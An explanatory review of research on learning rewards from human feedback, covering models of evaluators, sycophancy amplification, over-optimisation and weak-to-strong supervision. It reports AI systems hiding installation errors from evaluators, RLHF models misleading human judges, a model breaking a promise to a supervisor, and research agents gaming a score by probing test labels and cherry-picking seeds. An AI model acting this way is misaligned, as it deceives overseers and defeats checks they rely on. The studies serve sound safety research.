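$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Φ(s) is the bonus attached to situation s, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. We cannot tell from a noisily rational person's demonstrations whether the reward function includes such bonuses, but the best behaviour is the same either way, even in a new environment.

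Another ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 points for X and none for Y, and another gives 5 points for each. Both make the action worth 5 points on average, so a person who knows the odds would act the same way under either. If the alternative is a certain 6 points, the person should usually refuse the gamble.

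Now the learner moves to a place where X happens 90% of the time. The action is worth 9 points under the first reward function but still 5 under the second, so the gamble is the better choice only under the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large. Wherever the odds have changed, one can pick any value for the action and find a reward function that assigns it that value and still fits all the original demonstrations. Demonstrations from several environments would reduce the ambiguity.

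Comparisons can resolve this case, because an evaluator who directly compares X with Y shows which is better. Verdicts with the right sort of noise reveal even more. If evaluators never made mistakes, their verdicts would show only the order of the outcomes. Suppose they rank A above B and B above C. The values might be 10, 6 and 0, or 10, 4 and 0. A certain B is better than an even chance of A or C in the first case, but worse in the second. If evaluators' choices instead follow the noisily rational formula with a known β, the percentage who choose A over B shows how far apart their values are.

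Noisy comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour would determine the reward of everything that can happen, if the number of judgments were unlimited and the mistakes followed the formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people seldom match such models, and leave that problem to later work.

### When the model of the person is wrong

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan study how much a small error in the model of the person can distort the inferred reward. The distortion is enormous in the worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions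 that appear in the data, and real people are unlikely to have biases at exactly those actions.

Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that choices respond smoothly and consistently to rewards. For example, making chocolate more rewarding to someone who already prefers it must not make them switch to vanilla. The inferred parameters θ̃ then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

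where θ\* stands for the true parameters, π\* for the person's real behaviour and π̃ for the model's prediction. D_KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward, so the limit on the error itself falls by about 30%.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skilled play could mistake where they were aiming. The researchers gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with an imitation of the players. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred position.

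This is encouraging, but the researchers used the same imitation to stand in for the person whose reward the learner had to infer, so they already knew which direction would improve the model. The reward also had just one unknown number. The theorem does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that the right reward can be identified and is useful only when the model is already close to the person. Hong and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to learn people's biases from demonstrations showed this to be difficult without prior knowledge.

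Larger errors in the learner's model of a person can do more harm than the person's irrationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that a learner inferred rewards far less accurately when it wrongly assumed the person was noisily rational than when it knew the person's actual fault. One simulated person could see only four steps ahead, so they walked to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. The learner inferred that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

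A model of evaluators also has to specify what they judge. Suppose an agent spends its budget on a lottery ticket and wins in one attempt at a task, and saves the money in another. An evaluator who judges results prefers the first attempt, while one who judges decisions prefers the second. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes a formula for the second kind of evaluator, based on how far the decisions in each attempt fall short of the best possible ones. The formula assumes that evaluators can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in fields they don't know well.

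### People who act and people who teach

Someone who knows that a machine is watching may choose actions to inform it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff but only the person knows the reward function, so the person benefits from helping the robot learn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person's best strategy included teaching, and the robot did better when it interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

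Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, consider what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is trying to teach it. A literal person just does the task, while a pedagogic person acts to teach. Suppose the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on grass and pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

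Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it began with even odds and assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 2/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, it is certain that grass is forbidden. So when a literal person demonstrates and grass is allowed, a robot that assumes teaching is certain of the wrong answer half the time. The opposite mistake, assuming a teacher is literal, only makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be.

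Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game with shared payoffs. Let U with the subscript PL be the payoff when the person is pedagogic and the robot is literal, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

$$U_{PP}\ge U_{PL}\ge U_{LL}\ge U_{LP}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because teaching a literal robot works at least as well as doing the task while it watches. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

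They then used demonstrations from 60 people who moved across a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a points penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus for that person's success. Even from these participants, the literal robot inferred the reward function more accurately than the pedagogic robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. A pedagogic model described only 70% of these participants better than a literal model did. This mixture explains part of the result, but in simulations it did not lower the pedagogic robot's accuracy below the literal robot's.

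A robot can benefit from expecting to be taught if the teacher teaches as expected. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study a teacher who picks the most helpful example from each batch. They prove that a learner that also considers the examples the teacher passed over learns faster than one that ignores the teacher's intention. Milli and Dragan's experiment suggests that this advantage may disappear when people try to teach but do so in their own ways.

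### Skill at the task and skill at teaching

People may also still be learning what they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown chances of giving a reward, like a row of slot machines. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to use, and the person sees whether it gives a reward. The robot never sees the rewards and has to infer them from the person's suggestions.

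A simple strategy is for the person to suggest the same option again after a win and a different one after a loss. This works badly when the person plays alone, because they abandon the best option every time it loses. It works very well with a robot that knows the strategy, because each suggestion reveals whether the last option won, which gives the robot all the information it needs to play optimally.

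In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a person who used this strategy with the robot's help scored 3.5 points less than they would have by always using the best option. That was about half the shortfall without help, and close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best strategy for playing alone. The best solo strategy did slightly worse with the robot's help because the robot's training was imperfect. Across strategies, the more the suggestions revealed about the best option, the smaller the shortfall with help (a correlation of −0.82).

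The advantage disappears if the robot misunderstands the person's strategy. When it assumed that the person already knew the best option and made occasional random mistakes, the same person did about two points worse than with no help. Chan and colleagues simulated all the people, and real people may not follow any strategy so exactly. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to people whose behaviour improves over time. They prove that an observer can infer such a person's preferences in some settings, but that no such guarantee is possible in others.

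### Evaluators who differ

RLHF usually pools judgments from many people and treats everyone as equally reliable. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) instead lets β in the noisily rational formula depend on both the evaluator and the pair being compared. A Python specialist might have a β of 3 for two Python programs and a β near 0 for two legal summaries. If one item in each pair were better by one point, this evaluator would pick it 95% of the time for the programs and about half the time for the summaries.

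Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained simulated robots with four simulated evaluators, each with a different specialty. Sending each pair to the evaluator with the highest β, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task. On a balancing task it rose from 396 to 756, but the results varied widely over the five runs. The system was given every evaluator's β, which real developers would have to estimate. The model of the evaluators also keeps β positive, so evaluators outside their specialty guess at random. It does not cover people who are reliably wrong, whose mistakes a trained model may learn to exploit.

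Experts in the same field can also disagree because they have different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used detailed five-point scales for eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to apply them. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and error. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses to messages about ADHD.

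The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI system. One gave 92% of responses a 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to provide therapy. Averaging a 2 from the first and a 4 from the second gives a 3, which reflects neither standard.

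Jafari and colleagues used a measure of agreement that counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. Evaluators in RLHF often compare pairs of responses instead. If one psychiatrist scored everything a point lower, comparisons would remove that difference, but they would not remove a disagreement about which response is better. The study had only three psychiatrists, so it also cannot show how common each standard is in the profession.

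Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve disagreement. Developers could, for example, fit a separate reward model to each psychiatrist. The rule that a chatbot must say it is an AI would then be easy to learn, but developers would still have to decide whose standard the chatbot should follow. More ratings from the same psychiatrists would not settle that.

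## What training does with evaluators' consistent mistakes

Pooling verdicts from many people works well if they make mistakes independently. If 101 evaluators are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if all 101 share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 40% of questions, and they answer the rest correctly, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Pooling doesn't correct a consistent error like this one, which evaluators make in the same direction each time.

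Pooling judgments can also make a slight bias much worse. Suppose a crash is easy to overlook in neat code, so each evaluator independently picks the working program only 45% of the time. A majority vote of 101 evaluators then picks it about 16% of the time.

Casper and colleagues list several reasons why evaluators make mistakes. They say developers can reduce some of these, such as a lack of time or attention, or seeing only part of what the model did. They consider two others fundamental, meaning that better RLHF alone will not solve them: people cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well, and models can mislead evaluators.

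### How training amplifies a shared preference

In the first section, a reward model scored the program that crashes about one point higher because 73 of 100 evaluators preferred it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when a learner trains on scores like these. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but its mathematics applies to any behaviour that evaluators overrate.

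Training usually balances a high score against staying close to the starting model, π₀. The ideal balance multiplies the probability of each output y by an exponential of its score r(y):

$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{\kappa r(y)}$$

κ measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that at first 10% of the learner's programs are neat but crash, the other 90% are clumsy but work, and the neat ones score one point more. The share of crashing programs rises to 23% at κ = 1, 69% at κ = 3 and 94% at κ = 5. At κ = 5 the learner favors the crashing program more heavily than the evaluators did, since only 73% of them preferred it.

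Shapira and colleagues prove that the frequency of a behaviour changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(κr) over its outputs with and without the behaviour, and Z is the average over all its outputs. The behaviour becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model never shows it, p is 0 and there is nothing to amplify.

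Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose a user insists that 2100 will be a leap year, which is false, and the learner agrees half the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 3. Corrections therefore average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.3, and gentle training with κ = 0.5 lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 45%. But at κ = 1 the rate is 52%, and at κ = 3 it is 98%. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the early results, would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

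Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favored agreement, and the learner's behavior drifted in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty for agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising. This can help with a mistake that developers have already identified, but other mistakes may not show up in overall results. *CriticHack* (2026), for example, describes robots that completed more tasks after training on a learned visual reward, while one kind of failure became more common.

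A consistent error does less damage if the learner cannot exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites an experiment in which faulty tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward, but the learner did not exploit the fault over 800 training steps, and its accuracy on new problems stayed the same. In another case, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. The review still finds a judge's accuracy to be a rough guide to the outcome, since judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse and those right at least 92% of the time improved it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes that an overall error rate is not enough to predict the outcome, because consistent errors can delay progress, halt it or ruin the model, depending on their type.

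### Over-optimisation

The reversal in the leap-year example, where a little training helps and more does harm, is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human evaluations would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of about 90,000 pairs of outputs, then trained a language model on the smaller models' scores.

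Those scores kept rising during training, while true quality rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the change in true quality, R, with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The distance d is the square root of the D_KL measure from the previous section and shows how far the learner's outputs have moved from the starting model's. The first formula is for best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for instance, best-of-n gives the highest true quality at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 outputs. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million outputs, true quality falls back to the starting model's level.

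Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true quality fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger learner started out better and gained less, but its true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model as a smaller learner's. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier.

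Gao and colleagues also explain why random errors alone would not make quality fall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average, so training is less efficient but still helps. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs that differ from those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better in the original data, but a learner that keeps lengthening its answers eventually reaches a length where this is no longer true. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives another example, a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

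*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit formula for how that number affects the curve.

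These curves show what happens when a reward model mispredicts its evaluator's verdicts. Developers can make the predictions more accurate by collecting more verdicts, using a larger reward model, or getting fresh verdicts on the learner's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final quality. But they treat the evaluator as infallible, which they name as the main limitation of their experiment. If evaluators approve of programs that crash, a reward model that predicts their verdicts more accurately will pass that mistake on to the learner more faithfully.

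### When evaluators see only part of the work

Evaluators may all make the same mistake because they all see the same incomplete record. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who judges work by what probably happened, given what they can see. In one example, an AI agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the graphics card for computation. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can try the installation and log any errors, try it and hide any errors, or skip it.

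Suppose the whole job is worth 11 points if CUDA works, 1 if the agent skips it, −4 if the installation visibly fails and −5 if the agent hides the failure. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped CUDA or hid a failure. A trusting evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely values this log at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. A suspicious evaluator who thinks it is 90% likely values it at −4.4. The table gives the average value of each choice.

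| Chance that CUDA installs | Agent's choice | True value | Value to a trusting evaluator | Value to a suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Try, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try, hide errors | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | Skip | 1.0 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try, hide errors | −3.4 | 1.5 | −2.9 |
| 10% | Skip | 1.0 | 0.4 | −4.4 |

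When the evaluator is trusting, the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning the agent makes its work look better by increasing how much the evaluator overestimates it. In this example, the agent stops hiding errors only if the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

When the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the agent should skip it, but the suspicious evaluator would take the silent log as a sign of a cover-up. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation anyway and log the errors. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the learner gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it.

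Suppose that what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, that the behaviour that looks best is not really the best, and that the best behaviour does not look best. They prove that a learner trained perfectly by RLHF must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

If developers knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, they could allow for those beliefs. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF always learned the wrong behaviour, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account learned the best behaviour in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to identify the right values. For instance, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, so developers cannot tell from the verdicts whether the evaluator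 cares about the difference.

Their method requires the evaluator to have a belief about every possible sequence of events, which is unrealistic for complex work. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robotic hand in the first section grasped the object. If evaluators believe it did, the learner should treat their approval as approval of grasping. Similarly, a learner could treat the verdict for version A as a vote for working code if it knew that the evaluator believed version A worked.

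Developers can infer an evaluator's values from their feedback if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points to a program they believe is fast and 8 to one they believe is fast and readable, so readability is worth 3 points. If the evaluator always believes that programs have both qualities or neither, developers can infer only what the two are worth together. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, as long as the model they use can represent every set of values and verdicts that the exact model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

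### An experiment with human evaluators, and a dispute over it

The best-known test of whether RLHF teaches models to exploit real people's mistakes is by Wen and colleagues. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task was the programming one from the first section, where evaluators had ten minutes for each program.

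For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and one trained on judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, a method similar to how their evaluators checked code.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted before and after |
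|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain their mistakes. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the story questions, the model's fabricated evidence had become more convincing. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled evaluators much less often.

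Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the set-up caused much of this. The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer from the remaining text, and the reward models did not see the story at all. The learner could therefore neither find the right answer nor earn a reward for it, but it could still learn to argue persuasively.

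Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain in the other two settings. The programming code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

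Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They pointed out that many developers shorten texts in training. They also said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators have no time to check long sources.

That is a fair reason for limiting the evaluator, but not for hiding most of the story from the learner, so the story experiments give little evidence about a learner that could have found the right answer. The programming result is stronger, although the reward came from two simple tests rather than a model of human judgement. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in deployed systems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that, in a simulated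 marketplace, an assistant's selective use of true statements did more harm to users' decisions after RLHF, but its vague wording became less misleading.

### Learners that aim at the grader's approval

A model can learn evaluators' mistakes without any concept of an evaluator, because outputs that reflect those mistakes score well. A more capable model might work out what is scoring it and aim for a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The researchers tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from four stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

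A reward-seeker and a model that does what its users want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave the models false beliefs. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents which said that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and that users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The difference between the copies' code shows whose preference the model follows.

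On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents put those three in conflict with each other, the results changed much less over the run. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

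Another test had the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task it could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its training documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were swapped. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. All of these results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

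These experiments used a program as the grader, so they do not show whether models track a human evaluator's weaknesses. If a model did, the evaluator's limited skill would matter more. An ordinary learner repeats mistakes like those in its feedback, but a learner with a good model of the evaluator could predict which errors the evaluator would miss, even in a kind of work the evaluator had never judged.

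An evaluator's feedback would not discourage a learner from repeating the evaluator's consistent mistakes. Suppose an evaluator judges 95% of answers correctly, and the learner knows both the right answers and the evaluator's habits. If the evaluator's mistakes are random, a learner that always answers correctly wins approval 95% of the time, and no other strategy does better. If the mistakes are consistent, that learner still wins approval 95% of the time, but one that says what the evaluator expects to hear wins approval every time, so training favors it. An evaluator who was right 99% of the time would reduce this advantage from five percentage points to one, but would still reward the learner for matching the remaining mistakes.

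## Experiments in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one

A learner that copied all of its evaluators' consistent mistakes could never become more accurate than they are. To find out how much a learner copies, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small language models teach larger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a stronger learner trained on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than the teacher.

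Burns and colleagues first trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers from half of a dataset. The teacher then labelled the other half, with some mistakes, and a larger model, the learner, trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a measure of what the learner could do with perfect teaching. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the learner covers:

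$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{learner}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the learner 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A learner only as good as its teacher has a PGR of 0. A learner with a PGR of 1 matches the ceiling model, so in this example it would still get 20% of the answers wrong.

### The results from 2023

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about subjects from science to ethics, the learners nearly always beat their teachers. When a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, taught GPT-4, the learner typically recovered about half the gap. Larger learners recovered more.

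On chess puzzles, where the learner had to find the best move, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the teacher was not much smaller than the learner. With a given teacher, larger learners recovered less of the gap. Some learners with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no extra training. The PGR doesn't measure this, because it is calculated only from the scores of the learner, its teacher and the ceiling.

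The PGR was lowest in reward modelling, where the learner had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers human evaluators had preferred. It was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This task is the closest of the three to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements. The PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the learner to continue the conversations in the dataset, without the human preference labels.

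The learners copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training when real accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, but the researchers could identify that moment only because they had the correct answers. A learner that had unlimited data and fit the teacher's labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Larger learners copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Theorists have since proved that a learner can surpass its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making extra ones.

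### The confidence loss and bootstrapping

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce this copying by letting the learner disagree with its teacher. Their confidence loss adds a second term to the usual training penalty:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f_t)$$

Here f is the probability the learner gives to "yes", f_w is the teacher's, and f̂_t is the learner's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, which penalises the learner for differing from the target. Using both terms is equivalent to training the learner towards a weighted average of the teacher's answer and its own rounded answer.

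Suppose the learner is 80% sure a statement is true, but the teacher gives it 30%. Ordinary training pulls the learner down towards 30%. With α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the learner's estimate barely changes. The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, which gave the teacher's labels more influence at the start. They also set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch became "yes", because they knew "yes" was correct half the time. A person supervising unfamiliar work might not know the right proportion.

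With the smallest teacher and the largest learner, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller learners slightly worse. It can also make a learner more certain of a wrong answer, because the formula doesn't depend on which of the two models is right.

Bootstrapping replaces one large gap between teacher and learner with several small ones. The smallest model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which labels new examples for a still larger one, and so on up to the final learner. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models. This helped in chess, where small gaps had worked much better than large ones, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

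The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to teach Llama 3 with 8 billion. The learner beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The original experiments had also shown only a small effect at these model sizes. Other changes, such as having the learner relabel its own training data or dropping suspicious-looking labels, did not help consistently. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the larger model knows about these tasks.

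A later method, in *Trust Functions* (2026), drops suspicious labels more selectively. It uses the teacher's internal activity to predict whether each label is correct, and trains the learner only on labels predicted to be correct. Each trained learner can then teach a larger one, as in bootstrapping, and the gains build up along the chain. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels their teacher was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, with an accuracy of around 60%. If the teacher were a person, the newer method would need a substitute for the teacher's internal activity. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, require the teacher only to suggest a revision that doesn't mislead the learner, not to find the right answer.

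### AI agents that search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that AI agents had achieved a much higher PGR. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the learner was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two further tasks were to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct and whether a program was correct. Some test questions came from the same sources as the training questions, and others came from different or harder sources.

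Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The first trained the learner on all the teacher's labels, and the second only on the confident ones. The third, unsupervised elicitation, used the learner's own answers instead of a teacher's. The fourth trained the learner to write critiques that helped the teacher judge. The best PGR the researchers achieved on the chat task was 0.23.

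The researchers then gave the problem to nine agents, each a copy of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days, or 800 agent-hours, their best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, adds that agents without separate starting points settled on similar ideas but still achieved almost three times the researchers' PGR.

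One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on the fact that a judgement of which answer is better should not depend on the order of the answers. It uses contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find a signal inside the learner that reverses when the answers swap places. CCS needs no labels, but it does not determine which end of the signal means "better", so the method chooses the end that matches the teacher's judgements on most examples.

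The learner then trains on the teacher's labels, with much less weight on those that disagree with the signal. After that, the method makes small random changes to the learner's parameters and moves towards the changes that score best on unlabelled pairs. If p is the probability the learner gives to the first answer being better, and p′ is the same probability after a swap, the score for a pair is

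$$\big(1-|p-(1-p')|\big)\cdot|2p-1|$$

A learner that puts 90% on A in either order has p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, and scores 0.8. A learner that puts 90% on whichever answer comes first scores 0.16, and one that is always undecided scores 0. The final prediction combines 16 learners trained this way. The teacher shows the learner what to look for, but the last stage of training does not use the teacher's labels.

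The agents' most effective method also worked on the other two tasks when the researchers changed only its settings. It had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code result was about twice the best from existing methods. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, then combines the label with the learner's own preference by Bayes' rule. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78. On Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw those preferences out, since they tried only one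 simple way of doing so.

### How much depended on the score

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the correct answers and returned a PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set (data used to choose between methods). A person supervising a superhuman model would have no such score, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

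Some agents exploited the score directly. One trained many copies with different random seeds, kept the copy that scored highest by chance and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed one answer at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct labels for the five test questions they were least sure about. Others bypassed the teacher, for example by running the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

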